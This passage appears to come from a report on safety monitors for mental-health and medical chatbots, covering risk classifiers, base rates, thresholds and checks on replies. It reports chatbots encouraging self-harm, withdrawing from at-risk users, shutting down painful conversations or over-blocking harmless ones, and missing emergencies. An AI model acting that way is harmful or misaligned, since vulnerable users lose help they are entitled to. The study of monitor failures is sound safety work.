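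The system lagged behind the first psychologist by an average of 1.90 turns, but the median delay was 0, so most flags came on time and some came very late. If exactly half had no delay, the rest would have been 3.8 turns late on average. The average can't include conversations that the system never flagged.

The biggest problem with applying these results to a live product is that risk is much rarer there. About two thirds of the 400 conversations contained risk, and 92% of the system's flags were correct. In the random sample of real Ash conversations, only 1% involved suicidal ideation or self-injury. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the system would raise 92 correct flags and 1,485 false ones in 10,000 such conversations, so only about one flag in 17 would be correct.

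That estimate may be too pessimistic, because the study's safe scenarios were designed to trigger false alarms, and many real chats are more obviously harmless.

### What the verifier contributed

The conversation results don't separate the verifier's effect from the classifier's. In the study's supplement, Areias and colleagues ran the classifier alone and then with the verifier on two sets of single messages. One set is Aegis 2.0, an NVIDIA dataset that contains prompts written by people, and the other comes from CRADLE Bench. The last column applies the results to a setting where 1% of messages are risky.

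| Dataset | System | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | Classifier alone | 0.888 | 0.900 | 8% |
| Aegis 2.0 | Classifier and verifier | 0.877 | 0.984 | 36% |
| CRADLE Bench | Classifier alone | 0.890 | 0.925 | 11% |
| CRADLE Bench | Classifier and verifier | 0.881 | 0.941 | 13% |

On Aegis, the verifier removed 84% of the false alarms and kept about 99% of the correct flags. On CRADLE Bench, it kept the same share of correct flags but removed only 21% of the false alarms, and the confidence intervals for specificity with and without the verifier overlap heavily.

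Perhaps harmless prompts that fool the classifier are often easy to clear up, while posts from people in real distress remain ambiguous even after a careful check. People who talk to a mental-health chatbot are probably more like the Reddit posters, so the smaller improvement may be the better guide to how much a verifier would help in practice. A verifier could still be more useful in a conversation, where it has more context, but the study has no multi-turn results for the classifier alone for comparison.

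### The effect on the chatbot's replies

The comparison of replies used pairs of conversations that were identical until the first confirmed flag. One then continued with the safety system and the other without it. When the psychologists found risk in a conversation, they chose one of four ratings for how the chatbot handled it. The table gives the estimated probability of each rating, from a statistical model that accounts for differences between raters and between conversations. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

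| Rating | GPT-5-chat, system off | GPT-5-chat, system on | Qwen3.5-27B, system off | Qwen3.5-27B, system on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proper escalation | 62.9% (27.9 to 85.9) | 88.5% (68.6 to 96.7) | 28.3% (14.0 to 45.0) | 87.5% (66.0 to 96.0) |
| Response too weak | 31.5% | 6.2% | 63.9% | 4.3% |
| Response too strong | 3.9% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| No real response | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.1% |

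Most of the gain came from making incomplete responses complete, such as by adding a missing crisis resource or not returning to ordinary conversation too soon. Even without the system, neither chatbot often ignored the danger outright. The size of the gain is uncertain, ranging from 7 to 50 percentage points for GPT-5-chat and from 39 to 74 for Qwen.

With the system on, the two chatbots were about equally good, which is encouraging for clinics that can only afford an open model. But the chatbots without the system received no clinical instructions. A fairer comparison would include a chatbot that always has the same instructions in its prompt. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from detecting risk at the right moment and how much from telling the chatbot what a good response looks like.

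Over-escalation, meaning a response stronger than the situation called for, rose slightly with both chatbots. Areias and colleagues describe a modest increase for Qwen, but the interval for the change runs from −4.3 to +10.0 points, so there may have been no increase. More importantly, the psychologists rated escalation only in conversations where they had found risk, so the ratings leave out false alarms in entirely safe conversations. Those false alarms would be the great majority of flags in a real service, and they are where an unnecessary crisis response might put people off most.

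The psychologists also rated, from 1 to 5, how well each chatbot preserved its rapport with the patient. The estimated chance of a 4 or 5 rose from 55% to 70% for Qwen and fell from about 76% to 70% for GPT-5-chat, though the fall was not statistically clear. The scale is a questionable measure of rapport because its definitions also cover how well the chatbot handled the risk. A warm reply that missed the danger would get a 1, so better crisis handling could raise the score without making the chatbot any warmer.

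The use of simulated patients limits all of these findings. GPT-5-chat wrote their backstories, served as the verifier and was one of the two chatbots, so it may have recognised their hints of danger more easily than a real person's. Areias and colleagues acknowledge that real people in a crisis may be more ambiguous and inconsistent. A real user might also take offence at a safety question, lie in reply or close the app, and a simulation is poor evidence of how often this would happen.

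Verification also makes real users wait, because the chatbot can't use the clinical instructions until the check is finished. The study doesn't report how long this takes. OpenAI sometimes avoids the delay by running Safety Reasoner in the background and intervening afterwards if necessary, but by then the user may already have read the reply that the check was supposed to improve.

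## Setting the threshold between false alarms and missed risks

The operator of a monitor has to choose its threshold. A lower threshold catches more people in danger but also flags more people who are fine.

In *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023) compared two models using 5,992 text chats from SafeUT, a crisis counselling app in the western United States. Counsellors had rated 14.7% of the chats as moderate risk or higher. A neural network and a simpler model based on word frequencies ranked the chats by risk about equally well (AUROC 0.90 and 0.88), but they differed in their balance between false alarms and missed risks.

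| Model | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 62.0% | 7.1% | 59.5% |
| Word-frequency model | 39.5% | 2.2% | 75.6% |

In 600 such chats, about 88 would be higher risk. The neural network would find 55 of them and raise 36 false alarms, and the other model would find 35 and raise 11. The neural network would therefore find 20 more higher-risk chats but raise 25 more false alarms.

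As the threshold falls, each additional catch usually brings more false alarms, because the easiest cases are caught first. In the MindGuard test, the larger model caught 38 unsafe turns with about 34 false alarms, but catching two more added about 25 false alarms.

### Why most flags can be wrong

As the Ash example showed, even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms when risk is rare. At 95% sensitivity, MindGuard 8B wrongly flagged 5.4% of harmless turns. In its test set, 3.7% of turns were risky, so:

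positive predictive value = (0.95 × 0.037) ÷ (0.95 × 0.037 + 0.054 × 0.963) = 40%

If only one turn in a thousand were risky, the same monitor would do far worse:

positive predictive value = (0.95 × 0.001) ÷ (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.054 × 0.999) = 1.7%

The table shows what would happen in 100,000 turns at four base rates.

| Share of turns that are risky | Correct flags | False alarms | Positive predictive value |
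|---|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 3,515 | 5,200 | 40% |
| 1% | 950 | 5,346 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 5,395 | 1.7% |
| 0.05% | 48 | 5,397 | 0.9% |

The number of false alarms hardly changes, since nearly all turns are harmless in every row, but the correct flags disappear. The base rate in MindGuard's test was high because the psychologists deliberately played high-risk patients.

On a general assistant, a monitor would probably have a false positive rate below 5.4%, because a request for a recipe is easier to recognize as harmless than a message to a therapist. But for half its flags to be right when 0.05% of messages are risky, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 0.05% of harmless messages, less than a hundredth of MindGuard's rate.

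### How common risk is among chatbot users

The 0.05% in the last row is an estimate from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) of the share of ChatGPT messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. The better-known figure of 0.15%, from the same announcement, counts weekly users rather than messages and covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. Another estimate, which partly overlaps with these, is that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

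OpenAI warned that these figures might change materially, but it doesn't seem to have updated them. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) still relied on the 0.15% figure more than a year later.

*Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer independent estimate for mental health in general, based on running a language-model classifier over 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from a public collection. The share was 0.21% when counting only conversations in which an identifiable person explicitly asked for help with a psychological problem, and 4.90%, or 23 times as many, when counting every conversation that touched on mental health. Neither figure measures how many people were in danger.

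The broad estimate also shows how false positives can distort a measured base rate. Compared with human reviewers, the classifier had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 95%, and 67% of its positive results were right. With that specificity, it would label about 5% of conversations as mental-health related even if none of them were. The usual correction is:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

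With 4.90% flagged, the corrected share is slightly below zero, which is impossible. McBain and colleagues measured specificity on only 370 conversations, and the reviewers' yes-or-no labels may not match the broad definition, so the real false positive rate could easily have been lower. If it were 3%, the corrected share would be 2.3%.

OpenAI faces the same difficulty with much smaller numbers. If its detection system wrongly marked one harmless message in 5,000, those mistakes would account for 0.02 of the 0.05 percentage points. The true rate could also be higher than the estimate if the system misses many indirect signs. An operator planning a monitor would do better to test its plans against several base rates instead of relying on one.

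### Counting turns, conversations or people

A low error rate per turn can become a high one per conversation. Conversations in the MindGuard test had about 17 user turns on average, and at 90% sensitivity the larger model wrongly flagged 3.1% of harmless turns. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one false flag in a harmless conversation of that length would be:

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁷ = 41%

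Real errors aren't independent, partly because the monitor rereads the same history at every turn. A nurse who talks about dying patients may set it off again and again, while someone planning a holiday never does. The total number of false flags stays the same, but they land on fewer conversations:

share of harmless conversations flagged = average false flags per conversation ÷ average false flags in each affected conversation

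At a false-flag rate of 3.1% per turn, a harmless conversation of 17 turns gets an average of 0.53 false flags. If each affected conversation had three false flags, about 18% of harmless conversations would be affected instead of 41%, which would be better for most users but worse for the nurse.

Misses cluster in the same way. If errors were independent, a monitor that catches 90% of risky turns would miss three warning signs from the same person only once in a thousand cases. But if it doesn't detect the way that person hints at suicide, it may miss all three for the same reason. Operators therefore need to measure error rates on whole conversations, because they can't reliably calculate them from per-turn rates.

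The most useful unit for counting errors is whatever the response acts on. That is the turn if a flag adds instructions to the chatbot's next reply, and the conversation if it displays a banner that stays on the screen. For an alert to a parent, it is the person over a fixed period, because someone who chats often has many chances to set off a false alarm. If 1% of harmless conversations led to an alert, and the errors were independent, a person with 20 harmless conversations a month would have an 18% chance of at least one false alert that month.

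Counting people also shows how much work the flags would create. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gives more than 900 million weekly users. Suppose that each week a monitor caught 95% of the 0.15% of users with explicit signs of planning or intent, and wrongly flagged 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag about 1.28 million people correctly and 0.9 million wrongly, so 59% of its flags would be right. Even a monitor this accurate would need about 4,500 full-time reviewers if each flag took five minutes to check.

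### Putting a price on each error

Someone has to judge how bad a false alarm is compared with a miss. Once they have, a simple rule gives the threshold. Let p be the probability that a message is risky. A flag is a mistake only if the message is harmless, and staying silent is a mistake only if it's risky, so the expected costs are:

cost of flagging = (1 − p) × C_false

cost of not flagging = p × C_miss

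Flagging is the better choice when its expected cost is lower, which is the case when:

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If missing a risky message is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 51, or about 2%, and the operator should flag any message with at least that chance of being risky.

This 2% applies to the most doubtful flag. Positive predictive value is an average over all flags, including the obvious ones, so it should be well above 2%. If it is below 2%, as in the table above when one turn in a thousand is risky, the threshold is clearly wrong. In that case, the 95 correct flags are worth 95 × 50 = 4,750 false alarms, but the monitor raises 5,395. By the operator's own ratio, switching the monitor off would be better than running it at that threshold, and raising the threshold would be better still.

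The rule also needs a real probability, which a classifier's score usually isn't. About 38% of MindGuard's training turns were unsafe, so a score that was accurate for that mixture would be much too high for a service where risk is rare. An operator can correct for this with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't:

odds of risk in use = odds from the score × (base-rate odds in use ÷ base-rate odds in training)

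A score of 0.9 means odds of 9. The base-rate odds were 0.61 in training and would be 0.001 in a service with one risky message in a thousand, so the corrected odds are 9 × 0.001 ÷ 0.61 = 0.015, a probability of about 1.5%. The 2% rule sounds extremely cautious, but in this service it would call for a threshold score of about 0.92. In a service where 3.7% of messages were risky, the same rule would call for about 0.24. (Both figures assume that risky and harmless messages otherwise look the same as in training. An operator can check by asking clinicians to label a sample of messages from each range of scores.)

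In this rule, the harm from a miss includes only what a flag would have prevented. Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) point out in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* that only a minority of people who see a crisis line's number while searching online about suicide call it. If the full harm is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, but the system's response would prevent it in only one case in ten, a miss counts as 5 times as bad as a false alarm and the threshold rises to 17%. A more effective response would lower the threshold and justify more flags.

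### Who chooses the ratio

Companies currently set most of these thresholds. Instagram alerts parents who supervise a teenager's account if the teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm. According to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), the company studied how people search, consulted its suicide and self-harm advisers and chose a threshold of "a few searches within a short period of time". In *Introducing parental controls*, OpenAI accepts that its system will sometimes alert a parent when there is no real danger, and says this is better than staying silent. Neither company says how many false alarms it would accept to catch one more teenager at risk.

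Clinicians know more about what a missed crisis can lead to, and a regulator could set a minimum sensitivity. Users have the most at stake because they suffer from both false alarms and missed risks, and their preferences may differ from what a safety team expects. Varadarajan and colleagues questioned 202 people who had recently struggled with their mental health and turned to a chatbot for comfort. The more serious people's problems were, the less they favoured having the chatbot escalate a crisis.

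That can't settle the ratio, because someone who is suicidal may refuse help that they would later be glad of. People may also react to a real alarm differently from how they answered the survey. But the survey result is a good reason to involve people who have lived through a crisis. A company that asks only parents and clinicians will probably set a lower threshold than most of the people it flags would choose.

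### What each error does to people

The worst result of a miss is a death. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues cite more than 720,000 suicides a year worldwide and more than 20 attempts for each death. The woman in NPR's report had told only ChatGPT that she was suicidal, so no one else was in a position to notice. But nobody knows how many deaths a flag would prevent, and most people with suicidal thoughts don't die by suicide. Multiplying the number of missed flags by the value of a life would greatly overstate the harm of a typical miss.

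A miss can also leave a harmful reply unchallenged. The review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* describes a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These are self-reports without transcripts, so they can't show how often a monitor would have flagged the replies.

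The evidence on false alarms is weaker and consists mostly of reasonable arguments. Farinhas and colleagues contrast a mental-health chatbot with a coding assistant, which can safely refuse to write a malicious program. If a mental-health chatbot shuts down the conversation when a person talks about something painful, that person may feel ashamed and not mention it again. SonderMind (2026), a company with its own mental-health chatbot, calls these "door-slam" responses.

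Chatbots sometimes pull back from people who need them. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that an open model, OLMo-2-32b, appeared to withdraw as users disclosed more risk factors. Practising therapists helped assess the replies. The study didn't measure how this affected users, and no published experiment appears to have tested whether people disclose less after a false alarm.

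The survey by Varadarajan and colleagues indirectly suggests that some would. Most participants were already receiving clinical care, and their most common reason for turning to AI was that they didn't want to burden other people. An alert to a relative would create the burden they were trying to avoid. If they learned that sad messages could trigger an alert, they might not send them, and the monitor would then also miss more real cases.

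False alarms also affect the people who receive them. Meta acknowledges that too many unnecessary notifications would make its alerts less useful. At a positive predictive value of 1.7%, a reviewer sees 57 false alarms for every real case, and one who dismissed every alert unread would be right more than 98% of the time. Reviewers would find it hard to stay attentive.

### Flagging generously or with restraint

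The argument for a low threshold is that a death is irreversible, while most false alarms are less serious. It is strongest when the risk may be visible only in the chatbot conversation. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) applies this reasoning to teenagers' chats with Meta AI. If a teenager's intent is ambiguous, the company alerts the supervising parent, although it expects some of these alerts to be unnecessary. For now, a person checks every flagged chat before the company sends an alert.

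Some false alarms may also have detected real risk. Broadbent and colleagues had four reviewers reread the neural network's errors in the crisis chats. They found signs of suicidality in 60.6% of the 33 chats that counted as false alarms because the counsellor had rated the risk as low. A message to those people might have been welcome. However, the reviewers also judged 46.9% of the 32 missed chats to be lower risk after all, which makes the misses look less serious.

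Privacy is one argument for restraint. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are uniquely private. It would consider a referral if human reviewers found an imminent threat of serious harm to others. A false alarm can do much more harm if it sends police to someone's home than if it only displays a helpline number.

Restraint in flagging also makes sense when a flag would add little. Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. Each began with a simulated user disclosing suicidal thoughts, and the chatbot's first reply recommended outside help in 99.7% of them. The user then refused up to ten times. Some chatbots dropped the subject at once, while others were still repeating the recommendation after the tenth refusal. Chatbots urged the user to get help in 8,818 replies,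 but asked what was stopping the user in only 2.0% of those. Lowering a monitor's threshold would not have fixed this if the monitor responded to each flag by showing the same hotline again.

However, most of the opening messages in that audit were direct, and the users followed a script. A monitor may help more when the signs of risk are indirect, because the chatbot is less likely to offer help on its own.

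### A different threshold for each response

An operator can use the cost rule to set a separate threshold for each response, because a false alarm does more harm when the response is more intrusive. The ratios below are invented.

| Response | Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Act when the chance of risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Show a banner with helplines | 500 | 0.2% |
| Ask the user a direct question | 50 | 2% |
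| Alert a parent or other contact | 10 | 9% |
| Call the emergency services | 2 | 33% |

Several companies have something like this. Anthropic's classifier shows its banner even for fiction about suicide. Such fiction would be an absurd reason to phone someone's family, but the banner barely inconveniences a novelist. SonderMind has three levels: do nothing, show resources and continue the conversation, or block the chat with a fixed message. The middle level is for people who disclose something serious but aren't in an active crisis. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more intrusive step for adults who have nominated someone to be notified. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and trained staff then review the case before any message is sent.

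Asking a question is especially useful because the answer changes the probability. Suppose a message has a 5% chance of being risky, too low to alert anyone but high enough to ask. Assume that 70% of people at risk would give a worrying answer, and that 5% of the others would too:

chance of risk after a worrying answer = (0.70 × 0.05) ÷ (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95) = 42%

chance of risk after a reassuring answer = (0.30 × 0.05) ÷ (0.30 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 1.6%

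With the thresholds in the table, the first answer would justify serious action and the second would justify only the banner. But 30% of the people at risk would still give a reassuring answer, so the operator shouldn't treat that answer as proof of safety.

Graded responses ease the trade-off between false alarms and missed risks but don't remove it. If a banner appears in every sad conversation, people may stop noticing it. Each level of response also has its own errors, so a company that publishes a single sensitivity for the whole system omits the most important information, how often each response reaches the wrong person.

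### Whether the errors fall equally

A monitor that applies the same threshold to everyone can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. If most of its training conversations were in standard American English, it might misread harmless slang from another dialect as a threat, or miss a hint that would be obvious to a speaker of that dialect. Its overall results could be excellent even if its results for a minority of users were poor.

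There is very little evidence on how often this happens in health chats. Elbarbary and colleagues found no cross-cultural evaluation in any of the eleven studies they reviewed. In one of those studies, on American veterans, ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Gemini rated the most urgent cases lower than clinicians did and the least urgent cases higher, and GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran. Those models are now old, and the finding doesn't show that they did worse with veterans than with anyone else.

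The evidence on age has a similar gap. In the survey of 3,466 adolescents, younger respondents more often said that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or suicidal thoughts. They may get more bad replies, or be more likely to read a reply as encouragement. The survey can't show whether monitors miss more warning signs in younger users' messages.

Evidence is lacking partly because such a comparison needs many risky cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% sensitivity in one group and 80% in another, researchers would need about 200 risky cases from each. If 1% of conversations are risky, they would need about 20,000 conversations per group, and clinicians would have to find the risky ones without relying on the monitor. MindGuard's test set, with 42 unsafe turns, is far too small to divide by dialect or age.

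A monitor can have the same error rates for two groups and still produce less reliable flags for one of them. Suppose it has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate for both groups, but 1% of conversations are risky in the first group and 0.2% in the second. About 48% of its flags would be right in the first group and 15% in the second. The operator could make flags for the second group more reliable by raising the threshold, but the monitor would then miss a larger share of the people in that group who are in danger.

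## Checking the chatbot's replies for dangerous advice

Suppose a user tells a health chatbot in their second message that they take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The conversation moves on to sleep, an insurance form and a sore back. In their ninth message the user asks, "What can I take for the pain?" and the chatbot answers that ibuprofen is a good choice. Ibuprofen would be reasonable for most adults, but it can cause serious bleeding in someone on warfarin, and a pharmacist would normally suggest paracetamol (acetaminophen) instead.

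Whether a monitor catches the mistake depends on what it reads:

| What the monitor reads | What it finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The ninth message alone | An ordinary question about pain | Pass |
| The reply alone | A common painkiller | Pass |
| The ninth message and the reply | A sensible answer to the question | Pass |
| The whole conversation | A painkiller that is risky with warfarin | Flag |

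The monitor needs access to the whole conversation, but it must also recognize that the two drugs interact and connect two messages that are far apart. A small classifier could miss the danger even when given all the text.

### A classifier that reads one reply

Some replies are dangerous in any conversation, and a monitor can catch them without the conversation history. In July 2026, the Quebec research institute Mila and ROOST, a non-profit that publishes open safety tools, released a free classifier that detects replies encouraging suicide or helping someone attempt it. Its input is a single reply. According to ROOST's *Mila’s Suicide Prevention Guardrail*, the classifier is a fine-tuned BERT model small enough to run on an ordinary computer, and developers can adjust its balance between misses and false alarms.

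On 1,200 synthetic examples kept out of training, the model's F1 was 0.99. On a smaller set of indirect and coded replies written by people, its sensitivity was about 0.89, so it missed roughly one in nine dangerous replies. The lower figure is probably the better guide, because synthetic test examples tend to resemble the synthetic examples a model learned from. ROOST says the developers still need to confirm that it works on real chatbot output.

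The classifier can't catch a reply that is harmful only because of earlier messages. A user might hint for several messages that they won't be around next month, then ask whether to cancel a holiday. The reply "Yes, that sounds sensible" could confirm a suicidal person's plans, but read alone it looks like ordinary agreement. Mila (2026) describes the tool as an early version that doesn't replace human review, and plans later versions that can assess longer conversations.

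### An LLM judge that reads the whole transcript

*Automated Safety Testing and Reporting Application for Conversational Safety Monitoring* (Szoke, Hutzler and colleagues, 2026) describes ASTRA, which gives GPT-5-chat an entire conversation and definitions of eight kinds of problem, four in the user's messages and four in the chatbot's replies. The model then marks each problem as present or absent.

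Three clinicians wrote 100 test conversations, about half with 15 to 30 turns and half with 31 to 60. They made roughly half the risks subtle, such as a user calling life pointless. Two other people labelled each conversation, and a third settled the 6.1% of labels they disagreed on. The table shows results for six of the eight categories, with 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity.

| What ASTRA looked for | Sensitivity | Specificity |
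|---|---|---|
| User has thoughts of self-harm | 100% (84 to 100) | 100% |
| User has thoughts of harming others | 94% (71 to 100) | 98% |
| Chatbot encourages self-harm or responds badly to it | 74% (54 to 90) | 100% |
| Chatbot encourages harm to others or responds badly to it | 93% (68 to 100) | 99% |
| Chatbot flirts | 94% (71 to 100) | 100% |
| Chatbot is rude, repetitive or otherwise inappropriate | 68% (46 to 85) | 99% |

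ASTRA found every user who was thinking about self-harm but missed 6 of the 23 conversations in which the chatbot handled such thoughts badly. Its accuracy in detecting these failures was still 94%, mainly because 77 of the 100 conversations contained none.

A chatbot's bad handling of a risk is probably harder to detect than the risk itself, because it is often an omission. A user's suicidal remark appears in the text, but to notice that a reply is missing a question or a crisis line, the judge has to know what a good reply would have contained. The clinicians who labelled DistressBench also agreed more on whether a reply contained a specific item than on subtler qualities.

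The human labellers used the same instructions as ASTRA, which may have made agreement easier. ASTRA also judged conversations after they had finished, so the test shows that it can report a bad reply but doesn't show whether it can stop one. Szoke and colleagues say their findings are not evidence that ASTRA is ready for real-world use.

### Clinicians' judgement as checkable rules

An LLM judge gives a verdict, but it can be hard to find out why. Lyu, Wislocki and colleagues (2026), in *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules*, tried to make every verdict traceable. Two doctoral trainees in clinical psychology settled on four rules for replies in mental-health chats. (988 is the American crisis line and 911 the emergency number.)

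| Rule | When it fires | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis resources | The message signals a crisis or self-harm, and the reply contains neither 988 nor 911 | Blocks the reply and gives resources |
| Referral | The user's state is moderately serious or worse, and the reply suggests no professional | Adds a line suggesting one |
| Medication | The reply names a medicine and gives a dose or instructions for taking it | Blocks the reply |
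| Non-reinforcement | The context is self-harm or disordered eating, and the reply affirms the behaviour or gives a numeric target | Blocks the reply |

The system receives one user message and one reply. A language model, Llama-3.3-70B, answers factual questions about them, such as whether the reply names a medicine. A simple text search checks for 988 and 911. That produces sixteen facts, and the rules then follow mechanically. For medicines:

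the rule fires = medicine named AND (dose given OR instructions given)

Lyu and colleagues checked that the rules give exactly one outcome for each of the 393,216 valid combinations of facts. This check can't show that the facts are right, because the language model supplies fifteen of the sixteen.

The researchers compared the system with an LLM judge that used the same model and written rules, on 294 exchanges from the crisis study by Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues. The two agreed on only 104 outcomes (35%). Of 65 replies that contained 988 or 911, the judge marked 55 as lacking a crisis resource. When the researchers asked the same model a plain factual question, whether those 55 replies contained a recognised resource, its answer was yes for 54. Breaking a judgement into small questions seems to prevent some errors that better wording of the rules would not.

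The rule-based system also raised more false alarms. Measured against the clinicians' labels, it raised false crisis alarms on 39 of 81 messages, and the judge did so on 23. Each missed 2 of the 13 real cases. The rule-based system blocked 22 of 50 replies to plainly harmless messages, while the judge blocked 4.

Many of the system's unnecessary interventions come from its caution about uncertain facts. If the model can't determine how distressed someone is, the system treats them as highly distressed. On 500 borderline but acceptable health questions, it passed only 56 replies unchanged, added a referral to 364 and blocked 80. If it had ignored uncertain facts, it would have passed 471 and blocked 24. The clinicians kept the cautious setting after seeing how often it intervened. Lyu and colleagues have no evidence that this setting catches crises the alternatives would miss, and they say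 the system isn't ready for users.

Each verdict can be traced to a named rule and named facts, so the researchers could at least work out where the false alarms came from. After one revision of the rules and questions, the share of replies blocked on the 500 questions rose from 6% to 16%. They traced most of the increase to the rewording of the questions rather than the new rules, which would have been much harder with an LLM judge.

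The medication rule gives the wrong answers in the warfarin example. It would probably pass "ibuprofen is a good choice", which contains no dose or instructions, and block "take 500 mg of paracetamol", which would be safer. The clinicians wrote it to keep a mental-health chatbot from prescribing, not to find drug interactions. A rule for interactions would look more like this:

flag = user takes warfarin AND reply recommends an anti-inflammatory painkiller

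To apply it, the system would have to extract the first fact from the history, which it doesn't currently read. It would also have to distinguish recommending ibuprofen from warning against it.

### Wrong doses and unsafe combinations

A dose that suits one person can harm another who is younger, lighter or has kidney disease, so a monitor that checks advice about medicines needs facts about the patient. *MedConsultBench* (2026), a test of medical chatbots, includes a judge that receives these facts as a form. The form lists the patient's age, sex, diagnoses, allergies, other conditions, current medicines and relevant test results. The judge is a language model instructed to act as a clinical pharmacist and look for interactions, dosing problems and reasons not to use a drug. If the form lists warfarin as a current medicine, the judge would not have to search earlier messages for it.

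Putting the relevant patient facts close to the question probably helps a lot. In *RxEval* (2026), a test of how well models choose medicines, two Gemini models selected drugs to which the patient had a documented allergy in 137 cases. When the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt and reran those cases, the models avoided every such drug in 117 of them (85%). Some of the mistakes might have disappeared on a second attempt anyway, but the size of the change suggests that the models had mostly overlooked the allergies rather than misunderstood them. A monitor reading a long conversation could overlook such details too.

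*LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) describes a guardrail that evaluates the reply and the patient's context together. It checks for medical dangers, such as harmful dosage errors, and for replies that go beyond the chatbot's professional role. It also checks for replies that disclose a patient's condition to someone who shouldn't know it, even if they are medically correct.

Patients may give a chatbot wrong or incomplete information. *Detecting Clinical Discrepancies in Health Coaching Agents* (2026) compares what patients say with their medical records. In one example, a patient says they have no allergies and expect to be prescribed the antibiotic amoxicillin. The system finds their sinus condition and an old, stopped amoxicillin prescription in the record, and flags the discrepancy. The drug may have been stopped for a harmless reason, but a doctor would want to check. Most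 general chatbots don't have a medical record to consult.

If the user never mentions warfarin, a monitor that looks for drug conflicts in the text will find none. The chatbot's mistake is then failing to ask. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) lists several such errors, including a chatbot that suggested antidepressants without asking about drug allergies and another that never asked what else the patient was taking. A monitor could catch these omissions with a rule that the chatbot must ask about other medicines before recommending one. The rule would need to be limited to a list of drugs for which the question matters, because users asking about products like throat lozenges would find it tedious.

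### Missed emergencies

A reply can also be dangerous because it isn't urgent enough. *CareGuardAI* (2026), a proposed set of guardrails for patients' questions, gives "There's no need to seek medical care" as an example of harmful advice. The same sentence is correct for a mild cold, so a monitor has to compare the advice with the symptoms, which the user may have described over several messages.

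*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a consumer chatbot recommends the wrong level of care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and within days the researchers gave it 60 written cases. They varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and remarks from friends or family about the symptoms, which produced 960 responses. In each response, the chatbot had to choose whether the patient should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department immediately.

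ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), advising users to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. That figure attracted a lot of attention, but it covers only two conditions, severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions, meningitis and tears in the aorta, ChatGPT Health never underestimated the urgency.

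Some of the bad replies included evidence that their advice was wrong. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified the patient's carbon dioxide level as an early sign of respiratory failure, but then argued that it didn't prove immediate danger. A monitor that compared the reply's explanation with its recommendation might have caught the mistake without any history.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, argued that the test's format produced part of the result. The prompt made ChatGPT Health pick a letter and forbade it to ask questions. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health itself, which wasn't available in their region, so they ran the same cases on six other models. For the four emergency cases, the share of answers that weren't urgent enough changed with the format:

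| How the researchers put the case | Form of the answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | A letter | 17% |
| Reworded as a patient might write | A letter | 21% |
| Reworded as a patient might write | Free text | 50% |

Free text did worst, so these results don't simply vindicate the chatbots. But every free-text failure recommended same-day care, which counted as less than an emergency in the scoring. In 60% of free-text answers, the model also told the patient to seek more urgent help if a further condition was met, such as a worrying reading. Free text had the opposite effect in a separate experiment on a differently written asthma case. Three of the five models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, and in all runs when they could answer freely.

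A live monitor has the same scoring problem. "See a doctor today, and call an ambulance if you can't finish a sentence" may be good advice if the user can check and reply. If the user then writes that they are struggling to speak, the chatbot's next reply has to tell them to call an ambulance. The monitor can detect that the user has met the condition only if it has a record of the earlier advice.

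Newer models still miss some emergencies. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported a test on questions about breathing problems. Each model gave 50 responses to high-risk cases. ChatGPT-5.5 underestimated the urgency in 4 of its responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11.

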